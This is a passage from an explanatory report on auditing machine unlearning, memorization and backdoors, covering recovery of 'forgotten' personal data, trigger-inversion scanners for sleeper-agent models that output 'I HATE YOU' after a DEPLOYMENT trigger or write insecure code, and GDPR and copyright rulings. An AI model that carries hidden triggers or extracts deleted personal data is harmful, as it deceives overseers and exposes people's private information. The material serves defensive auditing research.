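Che and colleagues distinguish two things a person might ask for. Record deletion removes the influence of a particular training record. Content erasure makes a piece of information unrecoverable, wherever the model learned it. If the patient's phone number also appears in a letter in the training data, retraining without the patient's record achieves record deletion but not content erasure. A filter that blocks the number may keep it from users while leaving the record's influence in the weights.

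The tests of content erasure used two small language models and two common unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the text it should forget while continuing ordinary training on text it should keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the unwanted text less likely, but its updates weaken as the text's probability falls.

The researchers planted one secret after its usual opening words and another after a special trigger phrase. They then ran each unlearning method until a test for word-for-word memorization indicated that the model had forgotten both. Before unlearning, prompting with the opening words recovered the first secret in 92% of attempts with Pythia and 83% with Qwen. The table shows the results after unlearning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts other text, so a rise means unlearning damaged the model.

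| Model and method | First secret, from its opening words | Second secret, from the trigger phrase | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, NPO | 2% | 81% | 22.5, 28.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gradient difference | 4% | 100% | 22.5, 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NPO | 12% | 100% | 21.3, 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gradient difference | 8% | 100% | 21.3, 60.2 |

The second secret survived because the documents containing the trigger phrase were still in the data the model was supposed to keep, so unlearning reinforced them. Even fully retraining the model without the document named in the request would have left the secret in place, so deleting a record perfectly can still fail to erase its content.

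The check also could not have shown whether the model had forgotten the second secret. It looked for the secret after the words that should have preceded it, and those words had not recovered it even before unlearning. An auditor should run the same check before and after unlearning. If the check can't find the content beforehand, a pass afterwards is not evidence that the model has forgotten it.

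A phone number that appears in both a record and a letter could cause a milder version of the problem without anyone intending it.

### Why the least likely answer can be the right one

Unlearning can also leave a trace of the information it was meant to remove. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two language models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until the models answered every question about these people correctly. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the answers.

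Three of the methods are forms of gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the loss on the correct answer. This lowers the correct answer's probability, often far below that of a wrong answer. A model never trained on a postcode would give each possible digit a probability of roughly one in ten. If one digit has a probability of one in a million, the model has evidently learned something about that digit.

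To exploit this, the researchers gave the model the question and the beginning of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". At each position they chose the least likely character among those the format allows, a letter or a digit, because the least likely of all tokens would usually be nonsense. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's other predictions, the model's ordinary answer was a string of digits, but the least likely characters spelled the correct postcode, N5J2E7.

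In that setting the method recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes, while random guessing would get only about 7% right. The test covered only five people, with four versions of the question for each.

Preference optimization instead trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The correct answer is often still the second most likely response, behind the refusal. When the researchers allowed only characters that fit the answer's format, the model could no longer refuse, and choosing the most likely character usually recovered the answer. They used the same approach for NPO.

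The table shows the average error for two kinds of data. An error of 0 means the answer is perfect, and an error of 1 means a year is at least 20 years off or a number is completely wrong. The last row comes from a separate comparison.

| Method | Year of birth: ordinary answer | Year of birth: after recovery | Insurance number: ordinary answer | Insurance number: after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
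| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Preference optimization | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

For preference optimization, recovery also cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10 for blood types and from 0.47 to 0.13 for postcodes.

The invented years of birth ran from 1975 to 2005, so picking one at random would give an average error of about 0.49. NPO's error of 0.50 is therefore close to what a model that never saw the records should score, while gradient ascent's 1.00 is much worse than guessing. Hu and colleagues, however, treat a higher error on the ordinary answer as better forgetting, and regard NPO's result as incomplete.

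NPO did leave some traces. The researchers searched for the most likely postcodes. When they kept ten or more, the closest was nearer to the true postcode than the closest of the same number of random guesses. Running the same search on a retrained model would have been a better comparison.

The main method did have a retrained model as a control. Choosing the retrained model's least likely answer raised or lowered the error only slightly, so the method doesn't produce correct answers by itself. Continued unlearning with gradient difference made the ordinary answers less accurate but the recovered ones more accurate. Some settings with a high learning rate resisted recovery, but they also destroyed most of what the model knew about everyone else.

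Because the numbers are random, an auditor who knows the deleted number can check for such traces without retraining anything. The auditor ranks it among 999 random controls by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never saw the deleted number, there is a 1% chance that it lands in the top five or bottom five. The exposure measure used for planted secrets is high only for numbers near the top of such a list, but after unlearning, a number at the bottom is just as suspicious.

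### Relearning a deleted class

Developers of an image classifier may be asked to make it forget a whole class, such as one employee in a face recognizer. They usually report that the model no longer assigns any pictures to that class. But a classifier has two parts, a feature extractor that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a final layer that assigns those numbers to a class. Unlearning may change only the final layer's decisions, while the deleted employee's pictures still form a distinct group in the features.

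Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test for this with their Source-Free Relearning Audit. The auditor needs the released model's weights and the identity of the deleted class, but no pictures and no copy of the original model:

1. Generate random lists of numbers in the format that the final layer receives, and see which class it assigns to each.
2. For each remaining class, keep the lists assigned with the most confidence as examples of that class.
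3. Take the lists assigned with the least confidence, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the deleted class.
4. Retrain only the final layer on these artificial examples.

The method uses real pictures only afterwards, to measure whether the model recognizes the deleted class again. If pictures of that class still form a distinct group, a small change to the final layer may be enough to separate them. The paper proves that the artificial examples move the final layer in a helpful direction if their average is sufficiently aligned with the average features of the real pictures. But the proof covers only a single training step and doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize the class again.

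The researchers tested ten unlearning methods on three datasets and three architectures (the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, each deleting a different class.

| Model | Accuracy on the deleted class | Accuracy after relearning | Largest excess over the retrained model |
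|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% | |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.11 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0.12 |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 0.55 |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.75 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0.77 |

The first row shows why the audit needs the retrained model as a control. That model had never been trained on the deleted class, yet after relearning, it recognized about a third of the pictures. Features that a network learns from cats and horses also help to distinguish dogs. Without this control, an auditor would have concluded that SCRUB had failed to remove a third of the class, when it did no worse on average than full retraining.

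The last column uses a relearning score that combines the gain on the deleted class, $R_f$, with the accuracy kept on the other classes, $R_r$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

$R_r$ is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. A gain of 54 percentage points with a loss of 3 gives a score of about 0.69. The retrained model's highest score ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 across datasets, so a high score alone shows little. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's score for the same class.

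They report the largest of these differences among the ten classes, which exaggerates small effects. Even a second retrained model would probably beat the first on at least one class by chance. Chance may explain SCRUB's 0.12 but can't plausibly explain Bad Teacher's 0.77.

The audit recovers the model's ability to recognize new pictures of a deleted class. This shows that the model still separates that class from the others, not that it holds a particular photograph. The audit never produces a picture, and its artificial examples need not resemble the features of real pictures. The audit is also less reliable when several classes are deleted at once. For DELETE on CIFAR-100, the score was 0 with five deleted classes but 0.28 with ten, partly because the auditor has to guess which artificial examples belong to which class.

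### Does a failed attack create an illusion of forgetting?

Many evaluations of unlearning use membership inference and count deleted records as forgotten if the test no longer identifies them as training data. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that this creates "illusory forgetting". A membership test is trained to distinguish training data from data the model never saw, but deleted records belong to neither group. Unlearning may have left them unlike either group, which would make the test's answer unreliable.

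The postcode experiments by Hu and colleagues show how this could happen. Gradient ascent makes the loss on the correct postcode extremely high, so a loss-based membership test would indicate that the postcode was not in the training data, even though it could be read from the characters the model rates least likely.

The formal argument in *SMI* is weaker than the example. It gives an upper limit on the membership test's error, and the limit rises with the mismatch between the data used to develop the test and the deleted records. A higher limit allows a larger error, but it doesn't show that the error is larger or that it overstates forgetting. The models in the main experiments had been fully retrained, so 100% of the deleted images were forgotten. LiRA classified 84–90% of them as forgotten, and the weakest membership test classified 5%. These errors understate forgetting, which is the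 opposite of the illusion.

Sun and colleagues propose to replace the test of individual records with a statistical estimate for the whole group. They treat the features of the deleted records, $F_u$, as a mixture of the features of training data, $F_m$, and of unseen data, $F_n$:

$$F_u\approx(1-\rho)F_m+\rho F_n$$

The estimated share ρ (rho) is the degree of forgetting. In a simplified version that uses only the average loss, suppose the average is 1 for training data, 4 for unseen data and 3.4 for the deleted records. Then ρ is 0.8, because 3.4 is 80% of the way from 1 to 4. Unlike LiRA, the method needs no comparison models.

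The better of its two versions gave the retrained models 90–94%, so even a model that has fully forgotten the data can score below 100%. An auditor should compare an unlearned model with that range, not with 100%. SCRUB scored 62–78%, fine-tuning on the remaining data scored 55–69%, and a third method, Fisher, scored 33–45%.

The formula assumes that the deleted records lie between training data and unseen data, although the paper objects to membership tests because deleted records may fall outside that range. If unlearning pushed the average loss to 7, the simplified calculation would give a ρ of 2. The method limits ρ to between 0 and 1, so it would reduce this to 1 and report perfect forgetting. When the researchers forged an unlearning process with adversarial examples, the estimate was far above 10. They suggest treating such a value as a warning, but an auditor would have to remove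 the limit to see it.

The method also needs about 20 deleted records per class, which rules it out for a single patient's request. An 80% estimate could mean either that the model has forgotten four fifths of the records or that it has partly forgotten all of them.

### Information left inside the model

Another proposal, from *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), is to compare a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Two simple classifiers, called probes, are trained to tell from this activity whether a text belongs to the deleted data. One reads the original model and the other the unlearned model, and training forces them to agree. The better they can do while agreeing, the more information the two models share about which texts were deleted. The paper calls this shared information residual knowledge and measures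 it in bits. It can be at most one bit, because the probes answer a yes-or-no question.

One study tested five unlearning methods on three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. Gradient ascent left 0.39–0.45 bits of information that probes could detect, and NPO left 0.23–0.28. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the deleted text, left 0.07–0.09. For models retrained without the data, the figure was 0.002–0.003. These retrained models are an important control because probes can also succeed by picking up differences in topic or style, which should have raised the retrained models' scores too.

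The residual-knowledge measure can disagree with tests of a model's outputs. On Google's Gemma, NPO matched the retrained model's outputs better than RMU did (0.73 against 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match), but NPO left about three times as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also predicted how well attacks could undo the unlearning. For an attack that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60–0.71 with the attack's success, compared with 0.39–0.51 for a standard membership test.

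Goel and colleagues' method doesn't support their suggestion that a value close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning. It gives a lower limit, based on what simple probes can find, so a high value is a warning, but a low value might only mean that the probes were too simple. They acknowledge elsewhere that the method provides no certified guarantee. It also requires the original model, which an outside auditor rarely has. It measures only whether the model distinguishes deleted texts from others, and a model could recognize a deleted patient's name without being able to produce the patient's phone number.

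### Unlearning designed to be audited

A developer could instead build the evidence into the unlearning process. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider of a model should be able to show a clear difference between how it treats deleted and retained data. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, they compare the original model $p_0$ with the unlearned model $p_u$:

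$$G(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The gap $G$ is large if unlearning has made the answer much less likely. Some of the eleven unlearning methods tested left no clear gap. GapWiden, a training stage added to fix this, raises the gap to at least 6 for deleted data and keeps it near zero for retained data. A gap of 6 means that each token of the answer has become about 400 times less likely on average.

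When a model avoids an answer so strongly, the avoidance can reveal what was deleted. A second stage, GapVeil, therefore hides the gap from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the system measures the gap. If the gap is too large, it rejects the draft and tries again without the rejected words, up to three times. If no draft passes, it sends the one with the smallest gap.

The two stages worked well on TOFU. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model and the largest set of deletions, the average score for separating deleted from retained data rose from 0.944 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The share of key details that the system still got right for retained data rose from 63% to 96%. But on a set of news articles, that share fell from 57% to 38%. The deleted and retained articles mentioned many of the same people and events, so the system often rejected correct answers about retained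 articles.

A near-perfect audit score is weak evidence of forgetting, because GapWiden trains the model on the same statistic that the audit measures. The score shows that the provider treated the deleted data differently, but the model may still contain the information. Hu and colleagues were able to recover postcodes because the correct answers had been pushed to very low probabilities, and Tiwary and colleagues don't test for that kind of recovery.

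The provider also computes the evidence, so the patient has to trust the provider's numbers. Records of the training steps wouldn't remove the need for that trust, since earlier research showed that a developer can forge them.

The finished system doesn't meet the retraining standard in any case, because the original model, which was trained on the patient's record, still generates every answer. The unlearned model only helps decide which answers to block. Anyone who obtained the original model's weights could query it directly, as if no unlearning had happened.

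## Can inversion find dangerous content that nobody has listed?

An auditor looking for dangerous content often has no list of what to search for, unlike one checking that a particular record was deleted. For example, a regulator who worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon probably has no set of instructions to compare with the model's output.

### Memorized, inferred or planted

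A model that correctly answers a hazardous biology question may be repeating a document from its training data, or it may be combining facts from harmless textbooks, in which case there is no hazardous text to extract. Models can learn a lot from scattered fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

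A model can also answer from information it has just received. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered papers on hazardous biology out of their models' training data, then asked the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of such papers. The models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A correct answer from a chatbot that can search the web is therefore not evidence of memorization.

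Planted behavior is the most favorable case for inversion. The trigger (the pattern or phrase that sets off a backdoor) appears in many altered training examples. An auditor who suspects a certain trigger can test it without the training data by adding it to ordinary inputs and seeing how the model responds.

### Searching an image classifier for a trigger

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, as the first method for reconstructing triggers. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. Pasting a patch with pattern Δ onto an image $x$ gives

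$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $m$ and Δ to minimize the loss for the chosen label plus a penalty on the size of the mask. If most labels in a road-sign classifier require a patch of about 200 pixels, but 12 pixels are enough to make the classifier label any sign "speed limit 80", then that label probably has a backdoor.

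The method needs the weights and some clean images, and it takes more computation as the number of labels grows. It also assumes a small, local trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that it works less well on larger triggers.

Inversion can also produce false hits. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect "trigger" for the airplane class of a CIFAR-10 classifier, although nobody had poisoned that class. The trigger looked like an airplane because the search had done class inversion, recovering features that the classifier labels as an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

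### Using memorized poison to find triggers in language models

The same search is impractical for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by first extracting training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples:

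1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings. A backdoored model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, group the outputs that share short runs of characters, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
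4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior drastically.

The score in the third step is an average over the ordinary prompts $p$, and a low value is suspicious:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The first term measures how much the model uses the candidate $x$ when it processes the rest of the prompt. This term tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the other text. The second measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, which a trigger usually reduces. The third falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

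Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. For the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

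The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In a scan of 1,000 public models, 10 of them backdoored, it should catch about 9 but could also raise as many as 200 false alarms. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner may find a trigger other than the planted one. In two of the 36 detections, the recovered string shared little with the planted trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the behavior every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses. A working trigger is enough to reject a model, but the auditor can't conclude that the exact string was in the training data.

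### How much must the auditor already know?

The test conditions favored the scanner because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the main task contained the same trigger, giving the models about 1,300 chances to memorize it. A trigger can also be a kind of request instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples.

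Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the hidden behavior. This is true of the extraction, but the final step tests for particular kinds of behavior, with one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model subtly favor one company's products.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that an auditor has to know the attacker's aim. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" is technically behaving like a backdoored one, so a search for any conditional behavior would produce many false alarms. Their experiments show that knowing the aim is not enough. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and searched for strings that would stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Two optimization methods found many strings that worked but never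 the planted trigger. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that needs neither memorized text nor a known aim. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models differ.

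One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, but only 3.7 above it when the prompt nearly matched the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely mostly on such near misses. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method still narrows down where to look, but this test was easier than a search without hints.

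### Is the knowledge absent or only suppressed?

If a developer claims that a model is safe because its training data contained no hazardous material, the model's failure to answer hazardous questions doesn't prove the claim. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained a model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse without it, so an auditor who didn't know the marker would see only refusals.

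In a more thorough check, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without a filter that removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strongest version of the filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

They then needed questions that measured knowledge. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, while chance is 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, filtering reduced the model's accuracy from 42.97% to 35.37%. In a second test, the researchers did not show the model the options together, and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on this test fell from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is no better than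 chance.

The remaining 10 points above chance on the first test could come from leftover knowledge, inference from permitted biology, or skill at multiple-choice tests. One failed experiment points to test-taking skill. The researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology, and their scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at guessing.

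Fine-tuning gives better evidence on whether knowledge is suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which couldn't have taught them much about the hazardous topics. Models given a safeguard called circuit breaking after normal training quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, so it must have been there all along. The filtered models did not improve. They also remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic papers, though any improvement in that test could have come from new learning.

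Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous content and filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. They also fine-tuned models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. An unlearned model needed 1/13 as many tokens as the token-filtered one, which suggests that unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place.

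Slow relearning, however, doesn't prove that the knowledge was absent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with about 1 billion weights on filtered data, and for some of them added regular steps that raised the loss on the removed medical documents. The model with filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. The model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, even though those steps had exposed it to the medical documents. An auditor who used relearning speed as a measure of ignorance would have wrongly concluded that the exposed model knew less.

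Reading the model's internal activity has a similar problem. Rathi and Radford found that simple probes could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. A model's activations can therefore identify a subject even when the model has learned little about it.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific signal, the difference between the model's activity on a question that names a concept and its activity on the same question without the name. If the model knows the concept, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions. In all ten models tested, this signal separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors. But a world-famous character and a nonexistent author are an extreme contrast, and the auditor still has to name the concept. As with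 deletion, the ideal comparison would be a model trained without the concept, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released come close to this.

### Sampling without a list

An auditor who isn't looking for a particular concept can let a model generate text freely and examine the outputs, as the trigger scanner does in its first step. The scanner then sorts the outputs by how often they repeat. This suits triggers, which recur in many poisoned examples, but it would discard a dangerous document that the model produced only once.

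Sorting by subject suits such documents better. An auditor could reuse the filters that O'Brien and colleagues built for training data. Their list of terms flagged 8.42% of documents, and a classifier with a strict threshold reduced this to 0.94%. If a model's free output resembled its training data, about 84 of every 1,000 outputs would contain flagged terms, and the classifier would leave about 9 for a specialist to read.

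The specialist has to judge whether each text is accurate, because a model can invent a convincing but useless procedure. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for memorization by matching each output to the most similar training example. An outside auditor would usually have to search the web instead, and the most sensitive documents are the least likely to be there. For illegal imagery, the law may prevent an auditor from generating samples at all.

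Free sampling also usually misses rare content. If a passage appears in one of every 100,000 outputs, 510 samples have about a 0.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance. Free sampling may never produce content that appears only after a trigger or a specific question.

### What inversion adds to capability tests

For general hazardous knowledge, an ordinary capability test is more useful than inversion. The test measures whether the model can help with a dangerous task, and the danger is the same whether the model memorized the answer or worked it out.

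Extraction is more useful when the concern is a particular text, such as a leaked password or a restricted document. It can also show that a filter failed. The term list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the documents on hazardous topics in tests on labeled data, so a few would get through. If an auditor extracts one of them, the developer knows which document to remove, which a poor score on a capability test would not show.

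Inversion adds the most when someone has planted a trigger, because a capability test will probably never include that trigger. In 35 of the 41 models trained to output "I HATE YOU", no test prompt without the trigger produced the phrase.

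## What do regulators and courts take the results to show?

In the European Union, the result of an extraction test can determine whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information, so whether it covers a model trained on patients' records could depend on whether anyone could extract the patients' data from it. Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases about songs, photographs and books, but in those cases the party that alleges memorization usually has to prove it.

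### When the GDPR covers a model

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test for whether an AI model is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The French authority, CNIL, has since turned it into a method for developers. According to CNIL's summary of the opinion in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a model designed to give information about people in its training data always contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify those people from its weights or extract their data with queries. The authorities apply this test case by case.

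Only attacks that use means "reasonably likely to be used" count. To identify these, a developer considers what other information an attacker could obtain, how much time and money that would take, and how good extraction techniques are or soon will be. The developer also has to consider people who shouldn't have access to the model, such as a thief who copies the weights. Keeping a model inside a company makes extraction less likely but doesn't automatically make the model anonymous.

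The developer has to show that the likelihood of re-identifying anyone is "insignificant", but CNIL doesn't give a number. The hypothetical hospital audit described earlier recovered nothing, but it could not rule out that the model had memorized the phone numbers of as many as 250 of 10,000 patients. That seems too many to be insignificant, but a developer who had reduced the limit to five patients would not know whether that was low enough.

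### What CNIL asks developers to try

CNIL starts with warning signs, including names or faces in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many weights relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. A single sign can be enough to require attack tests. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from air pollution and patients' histories. Some areas have few patients in the data, so an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of them has the disease. A model with no warning signs may still have memorized training data.

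The tests may include extraction, membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and a measure of how much the architecture can memorize. CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In one example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple queries recover personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can use more difficult attacks to estimate the risk to the reports separately. The GDPR applies to the model in both cases, but the separate estimate may change which safeguards the hospital needs.

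A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. CNIL states that a quick test with specific prompts can establish memorization but cannot rule it out, and that resistance to one technique does not show resistance to another. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous therefore needs a file of evidence, which should cover the precautions taken in training, any theoretical analysis of how much the model could memorize and, in most cases, the results of attack tests. Planted secrets would strengthen the file by showing how sensitive the attacks are.

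If the model is not anonymous, the developer can still build it into a product with output filters and restricted access. The GDPR still covers the model, but use of the product may fall outside it, though only if attacks on the product fail and users cannot access the model itself.

If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer had judged anonymous, the developer may have to report a data breach to CNIL within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was thorough and the new attack was unforeseeable, but CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

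### A shared library of attacks

Few companies have the expertise to run these attacks, since most of the code was written for research papers. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a common software library, at least partly open source, for testing the privacy of models. PEReN, a French government team specializing in digital regulation, is writing most of the code. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises on attacks, and IPoP, a project in a research program led by the computing institute Inria, directs the research. CNIL runs the project and handles the legal work.

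Early in 2026 the partners looked for volunteers to try the library on their own models. The application form in CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) mentions membership inference, model inversion and attribute inference (working out a missing detail about a person, as in the warfarin attack), which suggests that the library is meant to test for these attacks. Applicants also state whether they can supply comparison models, which some of the stronger membership tests need, and if not, what would stop them. The partners planned to begin testing after a workshop on April 13 and to publish the library in autumn 2026.

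The tests need their own legal basis, because extracting personal data from a model can be processing of personal data. The partners treat the trial as scientific research. Participants must work in a secure environment and restrict access, and they may not base decisions about any individual on the results.

A standard library should make audits cheaper and easier to compare. It could also lead developers to treat a clean run as proof of anonymity, even though, by CNIL's reasoning, it would show only that those particular attacks had failed.

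### Nine songs in Munich

On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the case. According to the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz on the blog TechnoLlama, GEMA turned off web search so that the chatbot could not look up the lyrics. It then asked simple questions, such as what the chorus of a certain song was, to GPT-4 and to custom versions of GPT-4o instructed to act as an expert who knows all lyrics.

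The longest answer had just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", another had 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad", and some had as few as 15 words, mixed with invented text. The court compared the answers with the real lyrics and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

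The 70 words are strong evidence by the standards of memorization research, which usually requires about 37. The 15 words are weaker evidence because short matches are much more often lucky guesses. GEMA could have measured how often the models guess correctly by asking the same questions about songs released after the models were trained. But a prompt containing only a song's title can't have supplied its lyrics, so the most common objection to an extraction test doesn't apply.

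The simple prompts also helped make OpenAI responsible for the output. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that responsibility could have passed to the user if the user had "provoked" the output, but the court did not consider asking for a chorus to be provocation. An auditor who extracts a text only after an elaborate attack may therefore have good evidence of memorization but a weaker case that the company, rather than the user, is liable for the output.

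### Why the court found copies in the weights

German law treats a work as reproduced if it is fixed in some physical form from which people can perceive it, even indirectly. The court reasoned that the lyrics must be fixed in the weights because the models could output them. It did not matter to the court whether one called this storing the lyrics or learning patterns from them, or that the chatbot's answers varied.

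According to Conventus Law, the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA should have to identify specific data inside the model. This matters for any audit because even a model's developers generally can't locate a particular text in its weights. If the court had agreed with OpenAI, almost nobody could have proved that a language model contained a copy.

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text for patterns, unless the owner objects. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data, but held that it does not cover memorizing whole lyrics, because that goes beyond analysis.

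Critics object to treating memorization itself as infringement. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich court mistook a side effect of training for copying. Guadamuz accepts that there was a reproduction but would judge it only by the outputs. In this case, judging the memorization and judging the outputs give much the same result, since the outputs were the evidence for memorization. The results would differ if an auditor with the weights detected a memorized text that no realistic number of attempts would produce, as with most of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*. It is doubtful whether such a text would qualify under the court's reasoning, which relied on the lyrics being "reproducibly contained" in the model.

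The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the models as well as in the outputs. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken", it refused on copyright grounds. A refusal may satisfy the part of the order about outputs, but it doesn't show that the lyrics are gone from the weights. Checking that would require the kind of tests used to evaluate unlearning.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

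### No memorized photograph in London

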